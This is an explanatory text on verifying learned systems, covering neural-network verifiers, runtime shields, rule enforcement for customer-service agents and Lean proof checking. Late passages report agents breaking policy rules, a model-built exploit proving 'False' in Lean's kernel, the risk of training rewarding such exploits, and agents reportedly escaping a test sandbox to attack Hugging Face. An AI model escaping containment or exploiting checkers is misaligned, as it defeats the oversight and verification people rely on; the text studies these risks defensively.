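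Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but the system gives new advice every second as both aircraft move, so none of the properties rules out a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore examines whole encounters. It makes assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

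They started from every situation in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. To make the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. For each earlier situation, they ran the network to see whether it would have given the advice that leads to the collision. If so, they went back another second. If this led to a point more than 60,760 feet away, beyond the system's range, they had found a complete path from a safe distance to a collision.

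Rounding can create collisions that wouldn't otherwise happen, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found paths on which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. The networks are from an early prototype, and the result doesn't establish that the original table would have avoided the same collisions.

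This case supports both sides of the safety argument. Years of proofs about the networks had missed the collisions because nobody had specified the property that mattered most. But a mathematical analysis of trained networks did find them, so no real collision was needed to reveal the problem. Proofs about whole systems are possible if the systems are small. In the competition, verifiers also settled properties of controllers for tasks with two to six state variables, such as whether a system that starts in a safe region can ever leave it. Those proofs depend on a model of the machine, just as the braking rule depends on the road's grip.

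### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Many networks use 32-bit numbers, which store about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines that add numbers in a different order.

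In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just prove the network robust on them. They then searched near the edge of the permitted changes and found inputs that the network got wrong when it was run. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks containing very large and very small numbers, which caused the verifier to drop part of the calculation. This let them add a backdoor that the verifier missed. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

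Rounding is less of a risk with an honest developer, because it rarely changes an output by much. If the proof leaves a reasonable margin between the worst output and the limit, the property will almost certainly hold on the real machine too. Some verifiers also allow for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Until 2026 the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only approximately, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as right. The organisers now require the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted set. They give credit for a counterexample whose output misses its condition by up to 0.0001, but no longer treat it as evidence against another verifier's proof.

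Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition, including alpha-beta-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only if another verifier finds a counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tests, while no other verifier claimed more than 123. The people who set these tests had removed the cases in which they had found a counterexample, so the competition can't show whether ACT's additional proofs are valid.

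The language model Claude wrote the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, for its developers over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 tests with no known mistake. Even if these were typical cases and the organisers had caught every error, the 3/n rule would only put its error rate below about one in 1,000. A proof from such a program is much more trustworthy if the program also writes out the steps for a small proof checker. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

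### No formula for a pedestrian

Verifiers can prove useful properties of the ACAS Xu networks because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. A car's camera produces pixels, and a pedestrian is hard to define in terms of pixels, which faster verifiers won't change. A formula that picked out exactly the images with a pedestrian would itself be a perfect detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

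The most common substitute is local robustness, where a person labels one image and the proof shows that the network gives the same label to every image very close to it. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in one competition set for indoor robots. The camera movements in that set are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a pedestrian taking one step changes the image far more.

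A more ambitious substitute, used in another set, is a second network that generates a picture from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then has to prove that the network being tested estimates roughly the right distance from that picture. This lets engineers specify the property in terms of distances instead of pixels. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never produces fog, there is no guarantee for a car in fog. Only comparison with real photographs can show how much of the world the generator covers.

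Proofs about text classifiers have the same gap. For one competition benchmark, researchers collected sentences in which a user asks whether a chatbot is human or asks for medical advice. They paraphrased each sentence, used a language model to turn the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and drew boxes around these lists. The verifier checked whether a small classifier labels every point in a box correctly. It proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and an unusual paraphrase could fall outside the boxes, where the proofs don't apply.

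Engineers can sometimes specify how an output should change even if they can't say what it should be. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties for these networks require the estimate to move in the expected direction when certain measurements change. Violating such a property is an obvious fault, but a network that satisfies it may still give the wrong estimate for every part.

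Hand-written perception programs also lack a specification. Suppose a program reports a pedestrian whenever it detects an upright moving shape between one and two metres tall. Engineers could prove that the code follows this rule, but it would still miss a toddler, a person in a wheelchair or somebody who has fallen in the road. The rule is easier to criticise than a list of weights because anyone can read it and think of cases it misses. But trained networks replaced such programs because they recognise far more of the people in front of the car. The lack of a proof is therefore no reason to return to written rules for perception, and the choice between networks and rules has to depend mainly on measured error rates.

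## Rules that check a learned system's outputs while it runs

To prove that a trained network is safe, a verifier has to cover every output the network could produce. Checking each output as it appears is often easier. A program that does this for a machine's actions is called a shield. It checks each action a learned controller proposes against a specification. If the action complies, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes a permitted action or stops the machine. The guarantee comes from this check, so it does not depend on anyone understanding the network.

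### A shield for the braking car

Suppose a network drives the car whose braking rule engineers have proved, and outputs an acceleration ten times a second. At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop. With a stationary obstacle 53 m ahead, the network outputs zero acceleration. Holding that speed for a tenth of a second would leave 51 m, so the shield passes the action. At the next step the same output would leave only 49 m, so the shield applies the brakes instead, and the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

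The check depends on the proposed action as well as the distance. At 15 m/s the car needs 30 m to stop. If the obstacle is 32 m away, holding that speed would leave 30.5 m, which is enough. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would leave almost the same distance, but the car would then be travelling at 15.3 m/s and would need 31.1 m, so the shield blocks the acceleration.

The shield allows an action only if the car could still stop afterwards. So if the car can stop at the start, it can stop after every step, whatever the network proposes, even if its outputs are random. This guarantee depends on the assumptions of the braking proof being true, including those about the road's grip and the measured distance.

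### Computing a shield from a model

A person can derive the braking check by hand, but other specifications require more planning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute the shield automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the specification.

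To solve the game, a program starts with all the situations that satisfy the specification. It removes any situation in which every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining situation, at least one action is certain to keep the system within the set, and the shield allows only such actions. It can therefore slow a car long before the car reaches a cliff.

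Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inlet valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second when open, while up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to 6 litres could flow in during that time with none flowing out, so the shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Between the limits, the controller is free to learn which water levels save the most energy, which nobody knows in advance.

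Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, under the model, a violation could follow whatever the controller does next. The safety guarantee depends on the same model. If the inlet could actually deliver 3 litres a second, the tank could start at 93 litres, gain 9 more in three seconds and overflow, even if the shield worked as designed.

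Newer tools make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one grid world, the agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava, where even a sensible step carries some risk, so the user sets a threshold for the shield instead of requiring certainty. The tool can generate the model because the grid world is a program with known rules. For a real road, engineers would have to write the model and justify it.

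### Monitors and backup controllers

A shield can also check whether its own model still fits. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a technique that turns a proved model of a machine into runtime checks, so engineers know when and how to intervene. On the braking car, such a check could detect ice by comparing the measured deceleration with the assumed 5 m/s², but only once the car was braking, which might be too late.

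Justified speculative control, by Nathan Fulton and Platzer, applies this technique to controllers that use reinforcement learning. The learner may experiment with any action the proof permits while measurements agree with the model. If they stop agreeing, it tries to return to conditions the model covers. The original guarantee doesn't apply during that return, although Platzer reports a later version that tolerates limited uncertainty about the physics.

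The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that normally runs the machine with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A switch gives the simple controller full control before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. The simple controller may be slow or inefficient, since it only has to be safe.

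Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this pattern for machines with learned components. In their example, a drone counts as safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is approaching the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. Neither system uses a trained network, so engineers can justify both in the usual way. Designers can sometimes change a machine's task to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles.

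### Penalties encourage, checks enforce

Developers can also use rules during training by penalizing outputs that break them. Marra and colleagues warn that a better score elsewhere can outweigh a small penalty, so the network may still break the rules. An experiment on driving videos directly compared penalties with enforcement.

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) used 22 videos of about eight minutes each. People had drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights and given each box labels from a list of 41, such as "pedestrian", "brake" and "red traffic light". Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 logical requirements for these labels. Most rule out a pair of labels. For example, a traffic light can't be both red and green. Another requirement, quoted in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), is that a traffic light cannot turn left.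 Only about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label combinations satisfy all the requirements.

Six networks trained only on the labelled videos broke at least one requirement in more than 90 percent of their predictions, at every cut-off that Giunchiglia and colleagues tried for counting a label as predicted. All six sometimes predicted that a light was red and green at once. But many of the errors were probably omissions rather than contradictions, which may be less alarming. A typical prediction broke about two requirements, and a prediction with no labels at all breaks two, because every box must contain a road user or traffic light and every road user must have a location.

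Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a penalty to the training error:

L = α × Σ (1 − t(r))

The sum runs over all requirements r, where t(r), between 0 and 1, measures how nearly the outputs satisfy r, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network gives "red" 0.8 and "green" 0.7. In one version of the formula, t(r) for the requirement "not both" is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, so the penalty is 0.56. Training might lower both outputs to 0.6, which reduces the penalty to 0.36. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network still predicts that the light is both red and green.

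To enforce the requirements, Giunchiglia and colleagues passed each prediction to a solver, a program that finds the lowest-penalty set of label changes that satisfies all 243. No known method does this quickly in every case, but the solver took at most about a thousandth of a second here. The table gives the results for the network that performed best in the end. Accuracy is a score out of 100 that combines how well the network finds the boxes and how well it labels them.

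| Version | Accuracy | Predictions that break a requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Enforced, with as few changes as possible | 30.56 | None |
| Enforced, changing the least reliable labels | 30.78 | None |
| Penalty and enforcement | 31.81 | None |

Enforcement produced all of the compliance, but almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the penalty. Enforcing the rules with as few label changes as possible lowered the accuracy of all six networks, because this method doesn't account for which label is more likely to be wrong. Weighting the changes by the labels' reliability avoided this loss.

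Accuracy hardly changed when the violations disappeared, because consistent labels can still be wrong. If a red light is labeled both "red" and "green" and the solver deletes "red", the prediction satisfies every requirement and the car may drive on. The original contradiction was at least evidence of an error, so a cautious designer might have the car slow down when labels conflict instead of correcting them.

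Developers can build a limit on a single number into the network's last layer. If the maximum dose is 300 mg, the layer can multiply 300 by a number that is always between 0 and 1. Giunchiglia and colleagues also cite MultiplexNet, which handles rules with alternatives. For a rule such as "either no dose or 100 to 300 mg", its output layer would have a separate branch for each alternative, and each branch could produce only permitted values.

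### The flight that had already left

Software agents often look up facts in a database, so their actions can be easier to check than a car's. In τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, a language model handles requests from airline passengers. The prompt forbids the model to cancel a booking if any part of the flight has already been flown, but the test doesn't enforce this rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) observed in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that an agent can cancel such a flight anyway. A few lines of code in the cancellation tool could compare the departure time with the current time and refuse to cancel if the flight has already left.

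Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, and found that 85 percent state no verifiable requirements. Of the 80, 61 percent give the agent no safety or security requirements. For example, one benchmark tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport, but never instructs it to put safety before obedience. Another 24 percent set only a general goal, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining unsafe. Only seven benchmarks state verifiable requirements, and five were unclear. The review covers what researchers test, and companies that deploy agents may have stricter rules.

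Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements in τ²-Bench, in CAR-bench (a test of voice assistants in cars) and in MedAgentBench (a test of assistants for medical records). They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74 percent. Simple measures were enough for 95 percent of these 93. Most involved checking a tool's inputs before it runs, while others involved asking the user for confirmation in a fixed form or replacing the model's message with a prepared one. The other five requirements needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking where a piece of information came from.

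The shares were 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues generated one with language models. The combined share for the airline and car policies, which people wrote, was 86 percent.

The 33 requirements that code could not enforce were of four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with a patient. Others prohibited made-up information or prescribed the order of a conversation, such as asking for the passenger's details before the trip's. The rest required common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks for it, and passengers can ask in countless ways. Code could block compensation until the passenger's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would turn away most people with a valid claim.

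Hong and colleagues ran all three tests with and without the checks, with the full policy in the prompt both times. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one enforceable rule when it had only the prompt, and the share it completed successfully.

| Test | Model | Broke a rule, prompt only | Succeeded, prompt only | Succeeded, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
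| Airline (50 tasks) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant (100 tasks) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300 tasks) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks, the agents broke none of these rules, because the checks reject every call that would break one. The experiment didn't count violations of the rules that code can't enforce. When GPT-5 had to write its own requests to the medical database instead of using eight prepared tools, it broke a rule in 39 percent of ordinary tasks and 78 percent of hostile ones.

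A check could block so many actions that the agent becomes useless, so the experiments measured task success. Success rose in every comparison. The gains were statistically significant for the car assistant and for medical records with the prepared tools, but those on the airline test could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues attribute the gains to the message a blocked call returns, which identifies the rule it broke, so the agent can try a permitted action instead of finishing with a wrong one.

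Both models are old, and newer ones would probably break fewer rules. But even if a model broke none in 50 tasks, we could conclude from the 3/n rule only that it breaks them less than about 6 percent of the time. The check for flown flights takes almost no computation and covers every request, so there is little reason to rely on the model for this rule, however good it becomes.

Even these checks depend on the information they receive. Hong and colleagues' cancellation tool is meant to let passengers cancel only their own tickets. It compares the ticket owner's user number with one that the agent supplies. A fraudster could mislead the agent into supplying the owner's number, and the check would then pass. Taking the number from the passenger's login would avoid this.

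### When the facts come from a network

On a city street, a shield gets most of the facts it needs from learned perception. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never established where she was heading. A shield that braked for anyone whose predicted path crossed the car's would have had no path to check.

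Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can fully justify from guards that rely on a trained network for information. The second type includes several published safety systems for self-driving cars, which check every planned manoeuvre using the same picture of the surroundings as the driving software. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, a manoeuvre that would hit the pedestrian can pass the check.

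Like other backups, the guard benefits from having its own sensors and its own network. Its task can also be simpler, because it doesn't need to tell a cyclist from a pram if it keeps a generous distance from every object. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that such a network would be more trustworthy, but they consider this hard to demonstrate.

### Too cautious, or too convenient

A guard without learned perception avoids this problem but can act only crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A guard that can't tell a box from a rock would brake hard. To prevent this, the main system has to avoid triggering the guard, even when a better manoeuvre would be safe.

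Emergency braking also covers only some of the hazards. A US study sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at intersections.

A learner can also come to depend on its shield. Platzer gives the example of a car that learns to accelerate at full speed all the time because the shield always brakes before an impact. This can happen when the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner receives the reward for the safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this way of assigning rewards because the learner then never has to avoid unsafe actions, but they point out that the shield has to stay on after training. The alternative is to penalise the learner for proposing unsafe actions,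 which discourages them but doesn't guarantee that they stop.

This dependence matters because the shield's hardware or sensors can fail. Suppose the shield fails once in every 10,000 times the car needs it. If the learned driver proposes a dangerous action once a year, the two fail together about once in 10,000 years. If it has learned to propose one every hour, they fail together about once in 14 months of driving. So the quality of the learned driver still matters, and engineers should measure how often the shield has to intervene.

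### Symbols that have lost their meaning

Checking a rule correctly doesn't help if the words in the rule don't mean what people think. Suppose a network has to report whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian, and a rule stops the car if either is present. In training, the network receives only the correct decision, "stop" or "go". Marra and colleagues describe how it could then learn to report pedestrians as red lights. The car would still stop for both, so testing its decisions would not reveal the error.

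The error appears when developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the new rule allows the ambulance to cross, and the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, because the model satisfies the rules while giving the symbols an unintended meaning. The rule can't correct the mistake because, as Sun argues more generally, reasoning can't recover a distinction that the model of the world never represented.

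In another example from Marra and colleagues, a network receives three images of handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. More requirements would exclude some wrong readings but might not exclude all of them.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the intermediate symbols, so that training includes images marked "pedestrian" as well as "stop". This adds labelling work, which combining networks with rules was partly meant to reduce. Developers can also generate these labels with another model, but that model's errors may carry over to the system being trained.

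### Guard the network or improve it

Because testing can't establish very low failure rates, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with simpler ones. A conventional guard is small enough to analyse, so the justification for the whole machine can depend mainly on the guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second limits its behaviour if it drifts too far, and a third shuts it down. The strict safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The limiting system is there to make shutdowns rare, because they are expensive and disruptive. They propose a similar arrangement for a car, with a learned driver, a second learned system dedicated to safety, and a conventional emergency backup. In the cardboard box example, the second system might also fail to identify the box,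 but it could change lanes early enough that the backup never has to brake.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, because a single one would be too crude to suit every kind of road. In dense traffic, the car could use radar with emergency braking, and on a motorway, it could use cameras that look further ahead and slow down more gently. Another component would have to recognise which conditions apply, and engineers would need to justify that component too. Bloomfield and Rushby consider recognising the conditions a fairly simple task that might not require a trained network.

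The alternative approach tries to make the learned components themselves trustworthy, through better training data, closer analysis or proof. Platzer lists VerSAILLE, a method that combines a proof about a machine's physics with verification of its neural controller before launch. If the verification succeeds, the controller needs no shield for the verified property, so it avoids sudden interventions and cannot come to depend on a shield. The method works only for fairly small networks with inputs such as speeds and distances.

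Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals to extend such guarantees to AI in general as speculative. They also complain that people who take the rival approach often don't realistically assess the possible harm or how much confidence is needed. But they acknowledge that both approaches are necessary, because many guards need learned perception. For the drone or the airline's agent, a guard can get its facts from a navigation system or a database, and trusting the network instead would add risk for little benefit. On a city street, a conventional backup can prevent some collisions, but only a network can recognise a cyclist who is about to turn. The case for the car's safety therefore still depends partly on how often that network is right.

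## Letting a learned system propose and a symbolic checker decide

A shield on a moving car has a tenth of a second to check each action. When more time is available, a learned system can propose something larger, such as a complete proof or program, and a symbolic checker can accept or reject it before anyone relies on it.

### A program that arrives with its proof

Suppose a hospital wants a pump program that never gives a child more than 1,200 mg of a drug in a day. A language model writes one that keeps a running total and grants any dose requested while the total is below 1,200 mg. The model must also supply a proof that the total never exceeds the limit. No valid proof exists, because the program would grant a 300 mg dose at a total of 1,000 mg, bringing the total to 1,300 mg. The checker rejects any proof the model offers and returns an error message, and the model tries again.

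This time the program grants a request only if

total + dose ≤ 1,200

The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program gives either nothing or a dose that passed the test. So the total stays within the limit after any number of requests. The checker confirms each step of this argument and accepts the program.

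The model might have reached this version by sound reasoning, by copying it or by luck. The proof justifies the program in each case, so the hospital has to trust the checker rather than the model. The checker is a much smaller program with fixed rules. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, has such a checker at its core, called the kernel.

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust learned components as little as possible, but they accept this use of them. They say it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a plan, schedule or piece of code if the result passes verification tools that engineers have built and justified in the conventional way.

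### From the Olympiad to research problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies this loop to mathematics. Its neural network suggests steps, a search program explores the proofs that could follow from them, and Lean checks the result. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, AlphaProof and its companion AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result in a proof. This doesn't weaken a proof that Lean has accepted.

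A year later, an OpenAI language model did better without a checker. It solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Former medallists graded the proofs, and an expert had to read each one before anyone could rely on it.

That reading becomes the bottleneck when the problems are harder. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Language models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Scientific American reported that in a second round of ten problems, the AI systems together solved six or seven essentially correctly, but produced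 so much nonsense that people had to work very hard to find the good answers. A proof checker can do this sorting, but only for proofs written in its formal language.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after receiving about 4,000 problems. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

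OpenAI also published Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have only the text, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. A proof checker would reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, which a person can easily overlook, provided somebody had translated the argument into a formal language.

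Experts had not read all the manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish a low error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, and that the group stressed that its participation did not validate the results.

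OpenAI had done this differently in August, when it released only ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a Lean proof of every result. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have started with the Lean-verified manuscripts in October too.

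### When the proof is valid but the statement is wrong

A Lean proof establishes the statement in the file, which may differ from the statement people have in mind. Suppose the pump program resets its total at midnight, and the specification defines "a day" as a calendar day. The program can then give 1,200 mg late in the evening and another 1,200 mg soon after midnight. Lean would correctly accept the proof, although the doctor meant no more than 1,200 mg in any 24 hours.

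In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and check it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

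The Lean proofs in the October release also need human readers. OpenAI's catalogue of them listed its review status as unchecked when Kang and Kim examined it on 9 October for *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026). One entry, for example, concerns the zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The kernel can check the proof, but people have to read the definitions to confirm that the function in the file is the one number theorists mean.

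The same division of work applies to verified code. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust) pass many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of the proof to be written out. The tasks also differed between the languages, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. The results are a year old, and a model that can prove new theorems in Lean would probably do much better.

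A low success rate in this loop wastes effort but isn't dangerous, because the checker rejects the failures. The danger lies in the specification, which those tasks supplied. *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, also tested whether models could write the specification from a plain-language description. The best model got it right only about half the time. A kernel can't catch a wrong specification, so a hospital that lets a model write both the program and its specification still needs someone to read the specification.

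### Attacks on the checker

Nobody has to trust the proposer as long as the checker has no bugs, but a powerful proposer is also good at finding bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed a kernel error in version 4.32.1 after an OpenAI model helped find it. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the checker. An agent had turned one of these errors into two ways to prove "False", a statement that can never be true. Since anything follows from a false statement, a proposer could have used either to get any statement accepted as a theorem.

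OpenAI deliberately looked for these errors and reported them, and its October proofs use a version of Lean that includes the fixes. But training could also unintentionally lead a model to exploit such errors, because if every accepted proof is rewarded, one that exploits a bug gets the same reward as a valid one.

Weaker checkers, such as simulators and collections of tests, are more vulnerable. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 1,000. If a model submits 1,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. So a checker that works well for a few human submissions can fail when a machine submits thousands. One remedy for proofs is to run them through a second, independently written checker, because a trick that works on one kernel is unlikely to work on both.

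### One witness or every input

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The agents got out through the package registry, the only component with even limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

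Kang and Kim compare this attack with the October manuscripts. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program checked whether they worked. The candidates in July were programs that might break into a system, and those in October were proofs. Kang and Kim express the difference between the two cases in logical form. Let R(a, w) be a check that always finishes, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. The claim that some candidate passes is

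∃w R(a, w)

and the claim that every candidate fails is

∀w ¬R(a, w)

Logicians use Σ₁ for a claim that at least one example has some mechanically checkable property, and Π₁ for a claim that every case has such a property. An example that proves a Σ₁ claim is called a witness. The claim that a theorem has a proof is Σ₁, and a single valid proof is enough to establish it.

The hospital wants to guarantee that no series of requests to its pump program ever leads to an overdose, which is a Π₁ claim. Here w is a series of requests together with a number of steps to run the program, and this step limit ensures that each check ends. One harmful series refutes the claim, and only a proof that covers every series can establish it. An attacker, like the mathematician, needs to succeed only once, by breaking in.

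When a model finds no proof of a theorem, mathematicians lose some computing time but don't conclude that the theorem is unprovable. By contrast, when testers find no way out of an isolated environment, its owner usually treats it as secure and starts using it.

### Why a better model does not settle the matter

Kang and Kim prove that, for programs in general, an unsuccessful search for attacks cannot be conclusive, even when the model used was trained on every known attack. They start from Alan Turing's theorem of 1936, which in its modern form states that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If a procedure D could do this, we could write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if D outputs "halts" and halting if D outputs "runs forever". D would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption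 that it works for every program.

The same limit applies to safety. If Q is a pump program that gives an overdose, then for any program E we can write a new pump program that first runs E, without giving any drug, and then starts Q. This new program gives an overdose exactly when E halts. A procedure that correctly sorted all pump programs into safe and unsafe would therefore tell us which programs halt, which Turing's theorem shows is impossible.

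Suppose a model proposes a finite number of possible harmful inputs for each program, and the loop outputs "unsafe" if one of them causes harm and "safe" if none does. Every "unsafe" result is correct, because anyone can confirm it by running the program on the harmful input. But the loop must wrongly output "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it did so for only finitely many, we could list those programs in a table and correct their results, and the loop and the table together would classify every program correctly, which is impossible.

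The proof assumes only that a computer can run the model and that the loop always stops, so it applies equally to a model that has learned from every attack in history and one that tries inputs in numerical order. A better model is useful because it finds more harmful inputs before the loop stops, but for programs in general, failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The theorem doesn't give an error rate, though. Infinitely many programs can still be a tiny share of all programs, and the ones a particular model fails on might be programs nobody would write. Like Xu and colleagues' theorem about hallucination, it applies to symbolic systems too, so it is not a reason to prefer them to networks.

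It concerns procedures that have to handle arbitrary programs. Kang and Kim emphasise that it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, and the corrected pump program has a three-sentence proof. A computer could also prove that program safe by checking every case. The total and the dose can each take 1,201 values, from 0 to 1,200 in whole milligrams, which makes about 1.4 million combinations.

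Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and in principle someone could check every state it can reach. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real computers have billions of bits. For a large program, engineers therefore need a shorter argument, usually one based on an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out harm. An example is the pump's total staying within its limit.

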